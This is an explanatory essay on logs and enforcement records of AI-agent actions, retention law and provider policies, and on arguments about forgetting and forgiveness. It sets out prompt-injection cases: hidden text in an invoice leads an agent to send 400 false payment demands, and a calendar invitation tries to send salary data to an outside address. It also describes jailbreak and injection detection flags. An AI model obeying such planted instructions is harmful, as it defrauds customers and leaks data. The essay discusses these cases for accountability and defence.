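# Permanent Records of AI-Mediated Actions, Forgiveness and the Right to Be Forgotten

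## What is recorded when people act through AI systems

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. A user gives it a goal in ordinary words, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as an email account, a calendar, a payment service or a company database. The user usually does not watch each step, so the software around the model records what happens. The company that supplies the model keeps separate records on users who appear to break its rules. If something goes badly wrong, a court or a public database may also publish an account of it.

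The European Union's AI Act requires the systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically over their lifetime, so that someone can later trace what they did, and security engineers want those logs to be hard to alter. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, to have data about them deleted. That right reflects a much older idea, also behind the clearing of criminal records, that people should not be held to a past mistake forever. Whether AI records should be cleared in the same way depends a good deal on what they contain.

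### One action and what it leaves behind

In an invented case, a freelance bookkeeper keeps the accounts of a few small firms. Her AI agent can open the accounting software and send email. After a short instruction from her, it sends payment demands to 400 customers of one firm, none of whom owes anything. Some pay, and others complain to the firm, which didn't know about the demands.

| Step | What it leaves behind |
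|---|---|
| The bookkeeper types an instruction | The text of the prompt, the time, an identifier for the conversation and one for her account |
| The agent opens the ledger | The name of the tool, the parameters of the call, the data that came back (customers' names and balances) |
| An automatic check scans the prompt and the files | A safety flag, raised or not, and any decision to allow or block the next call |
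| The agent sends the emails | 400 tool calls, each with a recipient, a text, a time and a result, plus the agent's identifier and version |
| Customers read the demands | Nothing further in the agent's log; the traces are in inboxes, bank statements and the firm's complaints folder |

Much of this is close to standard. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a reference list of field names for software that monitors other software, includes fields for the tool's name, arguments and result, the conversation, and the agent's version. It also warns that message fields are likely to contain personal information.

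According to Microsoft's documentation for its Copilot assistants, each log entry records the user, the time and place of the exchange, and references to the files, emails or sites that Copilot opened to answer. Entries can also include the agent's name and version. Two fields are safety flags. "JailbreakDetected" marks a prompt in which the user seems to have tried to get the model to break its rules. "XPIADetected" marks a document in which the software found signs of prompt injection, an attack that hides text in something the agent reads so that the agent will follow it as an instruction.

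The log doesn't include the text people typed. It records each message as an identifier and a marker for prompt or response. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, Microsoft directs investigators to separate tools for the text. Someone who read only a log like this would learn that the bookkeeper's account started an exchange and that the agent opened the ledger, but not what she had asked for.

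A fuller record has the opposite problem, because it includes information about other people. Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University, gives an example in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A user asks an agent to schedule a follow-up with a doctor. The agent reads recent emails for context, sends the doctor's last message to an outside summarising service, and has a phrase translated by a service outside the European Economic Area. After finding a discharge note that mentions diabetes, it labels the mailbox "endocrinology". It then finds a clash with a union organising meeting and starts negotiating a new slot with the people attending. Navaie wants a searchable trace of the agent's plan, every tool call, the kinds of data involved, and where the data went. That trace would help anyone who later asked what had happened to their data, but it would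 also document somebody's illness and several people's union activity.

### Three kinds of record

An *accountability log* is a record of what an AI system did, when and on whose authority, kept so that others can reconstruct the action and someone can answer for it. Microsoft's entries are accountability logs, though they contain little detail. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) calls for more detail, including the state of the world at each decision point, the options the agent considered and why it chose the one it did. The paper acknowledges that those giving an account and those demanding it may disagree about what was relevant, and that the right level of detail may be unclear.

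Ideally such a log identifies the person who gave the instruction, the organisation that set up the agent, the agent itself and any helper agents it called on. In practice this chain is often incomplete. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an "attribution gap", meaning actions that ran on valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. It cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. This is a single industry survey, and the paper qualifies the figure with "if representative".

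Even a complete log does not by itself hold anyone accountable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) treats accountability as a procedure in which a forum can question an actor, judge the answer and require a correction. The log is evidence for that procedure, but the 400 customers could all appear in a flawless log and have no way of knowing it exists. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents on agents, mostly research papers, and found monitoring traces clearly described in 37 of them and a way for people to challenge an action in one. They chose documents rich in technical detail and could see only what developers had published, so the count is weak evidence about controls that companies keep private. It does suggest that designers have paid more attention to monitoring than to letting people challenge what agents do.

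An *enforcement record* is what a provider keeps about a user it has flagged, warned, suspended or banned. It is attached to an account and is meant to prevent further violations. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same months it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one reversal for every ten appeals. This ratio shouldn't be read as an error rate, because only a small share of banned users appealed and those with a good case had more reason to appeal.

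A ban does not always mean misconduct, either. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one of the grounds. According to the same page, warnings to customers who use the model through its programming interface, as companies building products on it do, depend on the pattern of violations across the entire account. So the provider's warning goes to the bookkeeper if she subscribes directly, but if she rents her agent from a software company, it may go to that company, whose account may cover hundreds of other users.

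The *public record* of an incident or a sanction exists to inform strangers. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports of harm involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently adjudicate every claim. Entries have fields for the alleged developer of the system, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. "Deployer" includes a person who intentionally used the system, so the bookkeeper could be listed as the alleged deployer. An editor would decide whether to name her. The guide advises leaving out the name of an elderly scam victim whose identity adds nothing, but a lawyer who signs a defective AI-assisted brief may be named if central to the event.

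Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court cases involving citations that AI tools invented. One typical entry gives a lawyer's surname, the filings at issue and the penalty, which was a year's suspension from practice before a federal court in Florida. The lawyer had told the grievance committee that he "may have used artificial intelligence".

A 2026 English family case shows that a record of what someone did can be kept without naming them. A woman who held herself out as a lawyer had filed an argument citing authorities invented by AI. She later asked the court to destroy the data about her and her family in the case papers, and the judge refused. She also asked the judge not to publish her name, saying this would amount to "character assassination", the Law Gazette reports. The judge named her because she had offered paid legal work to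 the public, but gave anonymity to every party in the case, including the public authority. *Erasure request in Children Act proceedings* (2026), a post on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, discusses the judgment but leaves out her name, partly because the judge had expressed some sympathy for her circumstances and she had referred herself to her regulator. The post still covers everything that matters about the ruling, but a client searching for her by name will find the judgment and not the post.

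### The bookkeeper, reckless or wrongly blamed

The bookkeeper's 400 emails can have two quite different histories.

In version A she was reckless. She told the agent to chase everything overdue, gave it a ledger she knew was out of date, and switched off the step that required her approval. The log is accurate. She owned up, helped with the refunds, and has behaved well since.

In version B, she asked only for a summary of overdue accounts. One invoice in the folder contained hidden text ordering the agent to send demands, and the agent did so using her login. Nothing triggered a safety flag. The log shows her account, her session and 400 sent emails, and a later reader will see her listed as the person who ordered them.

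Surapani and colleagues describe how their design would stop a similar attack. A user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a line asking for salary information to be sent to an outside address. A checkpoint between the agent and its tools labels the invitation's text as untrusted, blocks both the salary lookup and the email, and records the decision and what influenced the request. The user can then review the record. A similar label in the bookkeeper's log would let her point to the invoice, when the most readily available evidence would otherwise implicate her.

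Better cryptography would not help her. A digital signature can prove that the holder of a certain key delegated authority to an agent, but not that the person meant this particular email to go out, because a language model's reasoning comes between the instruction and the act, and that reasoning is not signed. Surapani and colleagues regard proof of intent as an open problem. A *tamper-evident* log, in which any later change or deletion can be detected, therefore protects the false entry in version B just as well as the true one in version A.

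Version A is a problem of rehabilitation, and version B is a problem of error. People use the same few words for the remedies to both, often loosely, though the words mean different things.

*Rectification* is correcting or completing inaccurate personal data. It is the obvious remedy in version B, where the entry should show that the order came from the invoice, but there is nothing to rectify in version A. *Erasure* means deleting personal data or making it permanently impossible to link them to a person. After erasure, the firm might still know that an agent once sent 400 false demands, but no longer whose agent it was. *Sealing* keeps the record but closes it to most people who could consult it. *Expungement* is a legal order or rule that removes a conviction or finding from a person's record, so it would arise only if a court or tribunal had ruled against her. Despite its name, expungement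 in many places seals the file rather than destroying it.

*Forgiveness* means giving up resentment or further penalty for a wrong while still acknowledging it as a wrong. People can forgive whether or not the record is kept. The firm in version A could forgive the bookkeeper and take her back while keeping the log. Erasure can also happen without forgiveness. A provider could delete her entry when a retention period ran out, without anyone having thought about her, while a customer who lost a week's wages to a false demand stayed just as angry. In version B, forgiveness would be an insult, because accepting it would mean accepting that she had committed the wrong.

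### Who needs the entry, and for what

In version A, a developer who wants to stop agents from emailing 400 strangers without a pause needs the sequence of calls and the software version, perhaps for years, but doesn't need the bookkeeper's name. The firm needs to know who received the emails and who was responsible until the money is back and any legal claim is over. The provider needs some link to her if it wants to notice a second episode. A business thinking of hiring her would want the entry with her name on it, and that business is probably the one she would most want to keep from seeing it.

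Shi and DiFranzo would meet these different needs by giving different readers different views of the same record. They suggest that an affected customer may need to see only the action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a route to a correction. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar test: developers, regulators, courts and affected users should each be able to answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. Both proposals help with the customers and the developer, but they help less with the prospective client, because that dispute is about whether past recklessness is relevant to a new job.

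Each entry raises separate questions about which purposes require keeping it, which require naming the bookkeeper, and who needs to see it. A single yes or no to deletion settles all of these at once, usually some of them badly. In version B, deletion could hurt the bookkeeper it was supposed to protect, because the stored prompt and the doctored invoice are her defence. If they are deleted before anyone has corrected the entry, the ban and any public report remain, and she has no evidence left to challenge them.

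## Who keeps these records, and for how long

Company policy mostly determines how long the bookkeeper's prompt and the doctored invoice are kept, unless a court or regulator intervenes. European law will require logs from some AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but this probably won't apply to an agent that chases invoices.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and identifying people by their faces. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. A small firm's payment reminders don't clearly fall into either category.

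Article 12, which the European Commission publishes in its online guide to the Act, requires providers to build systems that can automatically record events "over the lifetime of the system". The log must capture events that help people spot a risk or a substantial modification, and events that the provider and the user organisation need for monitoring. The article sets a fixed list of contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. This legal minimum identifies a member of staff, and probably the person whose face matched.

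The ability to record must last as long as the system does, but separate rules govern how long anyone must keep an entry. Article 19 of the Act covers providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Article 26(6) covers deployers, those who use a system in their professional work. Each must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records they must already keep under financial services law.

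Six months is therefore a minimum, and a company that keeps identifiable logs forever cannot cite the AI Act as its reason. These articles set no maximum, but the GDPR forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Data protection law can also override the six-month minimum, though it is hard to predict when, because the GDPR sets no retention periods in months or years.

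The provider and the deployer may both hold a log of the same event, so deleting one copy can leave the other in place. The people in the log may not know that either copy exists. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must inform individuals subject to AI-assisted decisions, but knowing that a system was involved doesn't tell them what the log contains.

Article 18 of the Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation, quality-management papers and conformity certificates available to national authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market. This period does not apply to logs. The documents describe the system and need not contain anyone's prompts.

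None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a month earlier the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The wording of the four articles stays the same.

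Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider has sold even one unit before the date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 and not significantly changed afterwards could run for years without any logging duty under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

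The same regulation could also make some records last longer, because it allows the AI Office, a supervisory body within the Commission, to order a company to keep all data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers AI built into very large online platforms and most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which would include the big chatbots. The provision sets no maximum period, although the Office may use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act. The Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, so a cautious company has a reason to keep evidence for its defence well beyond six months.

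### What the providers' own rules allow

For an ordinary assistant, the periods that matter are in the provider's privacy pages.

OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it or, on a workplace account, until the workspace's policy removes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Temporary chats, which don't appear in the history, can also stay on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days. Deleting a chat doesn't delete files that were saved separately, so the client's ledger could remain in the bookkeeper's account after she deletes the conversation that used it.

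Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) sets a default retention period of 18 months, which users can change to three months, 36 months or no limit. If they turn off the setting that saves activity, Google still keeps new chats for 72 hours. Microsoft stores conversations with the consumer version of Copilot for 18 months unless the user deletes them sooner.

Deleting a chat does not always remove every copy. Google has human reviewers read a sample of chats, and it keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes them. It disconnects them from the account first, but a chat's contents can still identify people, as a ledger of customers' names would. OpenAI's 30-day rule does not cover chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years if the user has agreed to training.

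Anthropic gives the most specific retention periods for content that breaks its rules. In *How long do you store my data?*, it promises to delete ordinary chats from its storage within 30 days of the user's request. If an automated system flags a chat as a violation, the company keeps the prompts and replies for up to two years, and the scores its safety classifiers gave them for up to seven. The same two periods apply to its commercial customers. Neither is a firm limit, because the company reserves the right to keep chats for as long as it needs them to combat violations.

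The gap between two years and seven matters a great deal in version B, where hidden text in an invoice caused the 400 emails. Suppose a classifier had flagged the bookkeeper's session as fraud. Anthropic could delete the prompt and the invoice after two years but keep the score for another five. Nobody could then check what the classifier had scored, so she couldn't prove it wrong. In version A, where she really was reckless, the arrangement suits her better because the embarrassing text is deleted and only the score remains. A provider that doesn't know which version it is dealing with should not keep the score longer than the evidence.

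The rules on banned accounts are vaguer still. Users can look up how long an ordinary request will be kept, but these companies' pages don't show how long a ban will stay on record. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to keep data from banned accounts and about banned content to protect its services from fraud, abuse and other violations, but gives no period. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* uses the same wording. Anthropic's page has no separate period for banned accounts, and Google keeps some data "for longer when necessary" for security and abuse prevention, without giving a period.

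OpenAI also keeps an audit record of each erasure request to prove that it complied. This is sensible, but it means the company still has a record that the person asked for erasure.

An employer's administrators may be able to read an employee's chats on a business account. OpenAI's European policy also allows the company to share data with government authorities, "industry peers" and other third parties if it decides, in its sole discretion, that someone has violated its terms. A ban at one provider could in principle lead to a ban at another. The policy does not specify how often OpenAI shares data for this reason.

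If the bookkeeper rents her agent from a software company that builds on OpenAI's models, the policy doesn't cover her content. She would have to read the software company's terms, and that company's contract with OpenAI would determine what OpenAI keeps and for how long.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a company's promise to delete data. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing the company for copyright infringement, suspected that evidence was being lost because people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats.

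The order applied even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT and many businesses that used the models through the programming interface. It excluded the Enterprise and education versions, as well as customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. Very few of the people affected had any connection with the lawsuit, and Wang denied individual users' requests to intervene.

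OpenAI told users that the order didn't change their control over whether the company trained models on their chats. It had always promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days unless it had legal or security reasons to keep them longer. For several months, that exception covered nearly every consumer chat users deleted.

For Europeans, the order conflicted with the GDPR, whose exception to erasure for legal obligations covers only those under EU or national law, not an order from a New York court. OpenAI could have invoked another exception, for data needed in legal claims, but that probably doesn't cover millions of conversations with no known link to the case. The company complied while contesting the order. Deleting the chats risked sanctions from the judge, which was the more immediate threat, while keeping them risked complaints to European regulators.

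Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end the order, and OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats stopped on 26 September 2025. The company returned to its normal deletion schedule, but it still had to hold what it had already saved and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The dispute then turned from preserving chats to disclosing them. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified chats, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The sampled chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so OpenAI had kept them in the ordinary way, before the preservation order existed.

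If the bookkeeper had deleted her conversation that summer, it would have stayed in storage because of a copyright dispute between strangers. In version B that might have helped her, though nobody was keeping it for that reason.

### Banned users who come back

A ban achieves little if the provider keeps no record of whom it banned. The user can delete the account, sign up with a new email address and carry on, which researchers on online reputation call *whitewashing*. To recognise someone who returns, the provider has to keep identifying details, such as a phone number or a payment card, to compare with new accounts. If people could have ban records deleted on request, those most determined to misuse the system would benefit most.

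Some dangers also become visible only over time. A single conversation about guns could come from a novelist or a hunter. A reviewer who can see months of conversations and an earlier ban has a better chance of telling whether the user is dangerous.

The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people, illustrates these arguments. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools had flagged the shooter's chats describing gun violence, that the company had banned the account in June 2025, and that staff debated whether to contact Canadian police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that was pressing the company to disclose what it knew, says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the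 activity, that some of them wanted to call the police, and that the leadership decided against it.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered both banning it and referring it to the police. She said the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

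The letter also disclosed a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return had missed. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public.

OpenAI still had its record of the ban eight months later. The reviewers had judged the danger too uncertain to report, and the matching system had failed to connect two accounts belonging to the same person. Keeping more data about everyone else would have fixed neither problem, so the case does not prove that providers should keep everything.

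The case counts against very short retention. If OpenAI had deleted everything about the banned account after 30 days, or even six months, then by the time of the shooting it would have had no record to match a second account against, and less to give investigators. O'Leary doesn't say when the shooter opened the second account, so it is unclear how long the record needed to last to catch it.

OpenAI had begun loosening its referral criteria some months before the letter. Reviewers can now refer a user who may pose a risk of imminent violence, even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. These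 commitments, made after a meeting with ministers, were not legal duties, and none concerned how long the company keeps data. OpenAI's European privacy policy, updated in June 2026, still gives no retention period for banned accounts.

### The privacy reply

Very few people who write about violence to a chatbot go on to hurt anyone, so even a careful review will pick out mostly harmless people. Suppose a provider flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the owners will later attack someone. If reviewers correctly pick out nine of those ten and wrongly pick out only 1% of the rest, they will have picked out nine dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the imbalance will appear whenever the danger is this rare. The 1,000 harmless people stay under suspicion for as long as their records are kept, and looser referral criteria will tend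 to add to their number.

OpenAI made a similar argument in a statement to the Globe and Mail, quoted by Edelson, which warned that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. The worry is reasonable, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in raising it at that moment. A teenager frightened by their own thoughts might also be less willing to describe them to a chatbot that keeps a file for years. The number of people who would hold back for that reason is unknown, and some of them might talk to a person instead.

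The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the safety argument requires little data. A company can recognise a returning user from an identifier, a date and a note of the rule they broke, without keeping the chats of people who were never flagged. But a record with so little detail is almost impossible to contest, which is the problem with Anthropic's seven-year scores. For serious threats, it would make more sense to keep the flagged text as long as the ban record, and to show it only to the people who review the ban and the user who wants to challenge it. Companies don't need to keep records nearly as long for accounts banned because they were opened in an unsupported country. Yet the retention periods that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't vary with the seriousness of the violation.

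| Record | Keeper | Period | Legal basis | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of a high-risk AI system | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | At least six months, once the duty applies in December 2027 or August 2028 | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6), subject to the GDPR | The keeper and the authorities that enforce the Act |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Provider | Ten years after the system reaches the market | AI Act, Article 18 | National authorities |
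| Data under an AI Office retention order | The company that receives the order | No maximum in the Act | AI Act, Article 75a | The company, the AI Office and other competent authorities |
| Ordinary chat | OpenAI, Google or Microsoft | Until the user deletes it (OpenAI); 18 months by default (Google, Microsoft) | Mainly the contract with the user | The user, some company reviewers, and the employer's administrators on business accounts |
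| Deleted chat | OpenAI or Anthropic | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Company policy, within the limits of the GDPR | Company staff |
| Chat read by a human reviewer | Google | Up to three years, even after deletion | Google's "legitimate interests" under the GDPR | Google and its contractors, without the link to the account |
| Flagged chat | Anthropic | Up to two years for the text and seven for the scores, longer if needed to combat violations | Company policy, within the limits of the GDPR | Anthropic, and authorities with a valid legal demand |
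| Banned account | OpenAI | No stated period | Company policy, on security and safety grounds | OpenAI, and possibly police or other AI companies |
| Chats saved under the 2025 court order | OpenAI | As long as the litigation requires | US court order | OpenAI's legal and security staff, and others only if the court allows it |

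## Arguments for letting records fade, and the replies

Organisations usually set retention periods with regulators, lawsuits and storage space in mind. A Canadian government schedule required officials to keep congratulatory messages to the Prime Minister for one year, and a typical company might keep telephone message pads for 30 days and its annual accounts forever. Blanchette and Johnson (2002), in *Data retention and the panoptic society*, observed that the people who write such schedules generally don't ask whether society benefits when old records disappear.

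They thought it did, and several later writers agree, though for different reasons. Some of these reasons would justify destroying the entry about the bookkeeper's 400 emails, while others would justify only keeping it from her next client.

### The fresh start

Blanchette and Johnson's argument runs roughly like this:

1. When records were on paper, keeping and searching them cost so much that many old mistakes dropped out of sight.
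2. Society gained from this, because people who could put a mistake behind them had more reason to reform and more chance to contribute.
3. Electronic storage has removed most of the cost, and the gain is disappearing with it.
4. Institutions should therefore limit retention on purpose.

American legislators had already let some debts and records lapse. Bankruptcy law cancels debts that a person cannot pay. In Virginia in the 1990s, a juvenile record of an offence that would have been a felony for an adult was due for automatic expungement when the person turned 29. Records of lesser offences could be expunged at 19, after five years without contact with the court. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, in force since 1971, required credit bureaus to drop most unfavourable items from their reports after seven years.

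These laws rest on more than sympathy for people in trouble. Bankruptcy also helps creditors, because it gathers all the debtor's assets in one proceeding and stops creditors from racing each other to collect. Blanchette and Johnson doubt that the law would have forgiven debtors without this benefit, and conclude that forgetting wins political support when it serves society as well as the individual. That support can also disappear. In *The Importance of Forgetting*, Basu (2022) describes how American states weakened the protection of juvenile records in the 1980s and 1990s, during a panic about young "superpredators", an idea that later proved to be a racist myth.

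The claim about paper is slightly oversimplified. Westchester County, New York, still had its first book of records, from 1684, when its computer tapes from 1977 had become unreadable. But an employer in another state could not search the 1684 book in a few seconds, and quick searching is a greater threat than storage to people whose records could be used against them.

The main objection is that letting a record fade can hide a risk from other people. In version A, where the bookkeeper was reckless, a new client who can't see the entry may give her the same kind of access she misused before. Blanchette and Johnson accept that people who never have to answer for their actions won't develop a sense of responsibility. They defend a balance between accountability and a fresh start, and the laws they cite all attach conditions. Bankrupts give up assets, young offenders wait, and borrowers live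 with a bad entry for years.

By that standard, the bookkeeper in version A has a decent claim to a fresh start, but not to an immediate one. If some customers still haven't recovered their losses, the comparison with bankruptcy fails, because her creditors have received nothing.

In version B, where hidden text in an invoice caused the emails, offering her a second chance assumes that she was at fault. A time limit could still help her, because it takes effect even if no one establishes what happened. Gary Marx, a sociologist whom Blanchette and Johnson quote, warned that a past that is always present harms people with "erroneous or sabotaged data" as well as people who have paid their debts. For someone who cannot prove that an entry is false, waiting for it to expire may be the only remedy, though a poor one if it takes seven years.

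### Self-censorship and bad judgement

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of public policy, worried about the effect of lasting records on everyone, including people who have done nothing wrong. Mayer-Schönberger (2007), in *Useful Void*, proposed making forgetting the default again through a mixture of law and technology, and expanded the argument in his book *Delete* (2009). It has these steps:

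1. Cheap storage and good search allow strangers to retrieve what a person wrote or did online many years later.
2. Those strangers often see it without the circumstances that made sense of it.
3. People who expect this will hold back from harmless or valuable speech, and people who have every detail of the past in front of them will judge the present badly.
4. Information should therefore disappear after a time unless someone chooses to keep it.

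The point about judgement rests on a view of how memory works. In a 2010 interview with The Privacy Advisor, Mayer-Schönberger said that forgetting lets people generalise, and that people with near-perfect memories complain that they cannot shut out the details of their past. It is uncertain whether this applies to databases as well as brains. *Don't forget forgetting* (Singer, Bramson and colleagues, 2019) reports computer simulations in which how individuals forget can affect a group's knowledge as much as how they share information. This is a reason to study forgetting, but it doesn't show that more forgetting is better.

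*Delete* relies on two stories. In one, a trainee teacher in Pennsylvania was denied her certificate after her supervisors learned of a MySpace photo that appeared to show her drunk. In the other, American border officials turned away a Canadian psychotherapist because of his LSD use in the 1960s. In his Wall Street Journal review, *When Folly Is Forever* (2009), Adam Keiper argued that neither story fits the book's argument. The judge in the teacher's case had described several other problems with her competence. The psychotherapist had written about his drug use at length as recently as 2001, and the border guard found that article.

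Farrell (2009), in *Book of the week*, thought the fears might be overstated, since anecdotes are weak evidence, hard drives fail and links stop working. But he accepted that a few frightening stories can silence many people even if such cases remain rare. Neither reviewer measures this chilling effect.

When The Privacy Advisor asked why the harms of perfect memory should outweigh the benefits, Mayer-Schönberger doubted that anyone could calculate the balance. He argued from precaution that societies should avoid a path they cannot later correct. This argument is weak because deletion cannot be reversed either. A society that keeps too many records can delete some later, although by then people may have learned to keep quiet.

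Keiper also asked what was so bad about a little self-censorship. He has a point in version A. If a lasting log makes the bookkeeper think twice before switching off an approval step, it prevents some recklessness without suppressing valuable speech. Mayer-Schönberger was worried about people censoring their opinions and protest. An accountability log can contain both speech (the words someone typed) and action (the emails the agent then sent). Mayer-Schönberger's argument is much stronger for the words, particularly when a user has asked an assistant about an illness or a grievance against an employer.

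In version B, though, deleting the words would take away the bookkeeper's defence. She suffers from the loss of context that Mayer-Schönberger describes, and attaching the invoice to the entry would fix it. He rejected preserving full context as a general answer because, as Blanchette notes in a review of *Delete*, it would require even more comprehensive recording, but the bookkeeper needs only her prompt and one invoice.

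### Expiry dates and their critics

Mayer-Schönberger proposed giving each piece of information an expiry date. In the first version, which Schneier summarised in *Teaching Computers How to Forget* (2007), a law would require software makers to make forgetting the default. An online music shop could keep records of a customer's purchases only for a limited time. Cameras would set photos to expire after a year or two, and anyone who wanted to keep a picture could enter a date 10,000 years away. The version in *Delete* put more weight on the user's choice. People saving a file would have to enter an expiry date as well as a name, which would make them think about how long the information mattered.

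Schneier's readers quickly found problems with expiry dates. Somebody will always keep a copy, and most users will click whatever button lets them keep everything. If the photographer wants to keep a picture and the person in it doesn't, the software cannot determine whose date applies. Koops, a legal scholar, identified a related problem. Others generate much of the information about a person, and he calls this information a "data shadow". The bookkeeper, for example, typed one short instruction, while the agent, the customers and the firm produced nearly everything else in the record.

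Mayer-Schönberger never claimed that expiry dates would be enough, and told The Privacy Advisor that there was "no silver bullet". The objections are strong against a scheme for everybody's cameras but weaker against one for AI providers, because a provider knows when it created a record, controls most of the copies and can delete them automatically. Google's retention settings for Gemini chats already work much like an expiry date. A scheme for providers would still have to settle whose date applies, since the bookkeeper shouldn't be able to set one for evidence that her customers need.

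### Forgiveness needs something to forgive

The moral argument for release is older than either of these. Hannah Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), treated forgiveness as the remedy for the fact that nobody can undo what they have done. Applied to records, her thought becomes:

1. People cannot undo their actions or foresee everything that will follow from them.
2. Unless others release them, a single deed can define them for good and leave them unable to begin anything new.
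3. A permanent record stands in the way of that release.
4. The record should therefore end.

The first two steps of this argument come from Arendt, who was writing about people rather than records. The step about records is closer to Mayer-Schönberger. IAPP's *Should we remember to forget* (2010) quotes him asking whether we want a future that is "forever unforgiving because it is unforgetting".

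Many philosophers would reject that step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, the usual view is that a person who forgives still judges that the act was wrong and that the wrongdoer is to blame. The philosopher Charles Griswold says that a victim forgives a wrongdoer for a particular act, and so must have that act in mind. Avishai Margalit, in *The Ethics of Memory*, describes forgiving as covering up a wrong and choosing to disregard it, rather than blotting it out. Hieronymi (1999) cites Jeffrie Murphy's contrast between forgiving, which people do for a reason, and forgetting, which "may just happen". She adds that a victim who stops being angry only because she no longer cares about right and wrong has not forgiven.

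On this view, early deletion could prevent forgiveness. Most of the 400 customers know only that a firm sent them a false demand. If the entry disappears before anyone tells them who was responsible and why, they may calm down, but they cannot forgive the bookkeeper. Jones and Tierney go further in *Forgetting to Un-Forgive*, arguing that forgetting a wrong, or who did it, can undo forgiveness the victim has already given.

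The best reply separates forgiving from what comes later. Luke Russell, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, reads "forgive and forget" as advice to forgive first and eventually forget. Reminders after forgiving can do real damage. Farrell observes that rereading an old angry email can bring the anger back even after the reader has forgiven the sender, and Basu mentions a man with an abnormally complete memory who says he finds it harder to forgive. *Forgiveness out of control* (2021) questions whether people can forgive at will, and argues that Margalit was wrong to separate forgiving from forgetting. If forgiveness is partly involuntary, then people's circumstances matter, including how often search results remind them of the old wrong.

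A common view is that only the victim can forgive, though some philosophers think people close to the victim can too. A provider that removes a ban therefore acts more like an official granting a pardon. In version B, the right response is what philosophers call an *excuse*, rather than forgiveness or a pardon, because the person did not know what was happening and was not to blame. The firm should say so publicly.

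### The case for permanent records

**Victims.** In version A, the customers have a claim to know why they received a false demand and who was responsible, even if the bookkeeper wants to move on. De Baets (2016), in *A historian's view on the right to be forgotten*, cites United Nations principles under which victims' families keep their right to the truth even when the perpetrators receive an amnesty. Those principles concern grave human rights violations, so a false invoice is a much weaker case. But the same reasoning applies, because an authority can excuse someone from a penalty without removing other people's right to an explanation.

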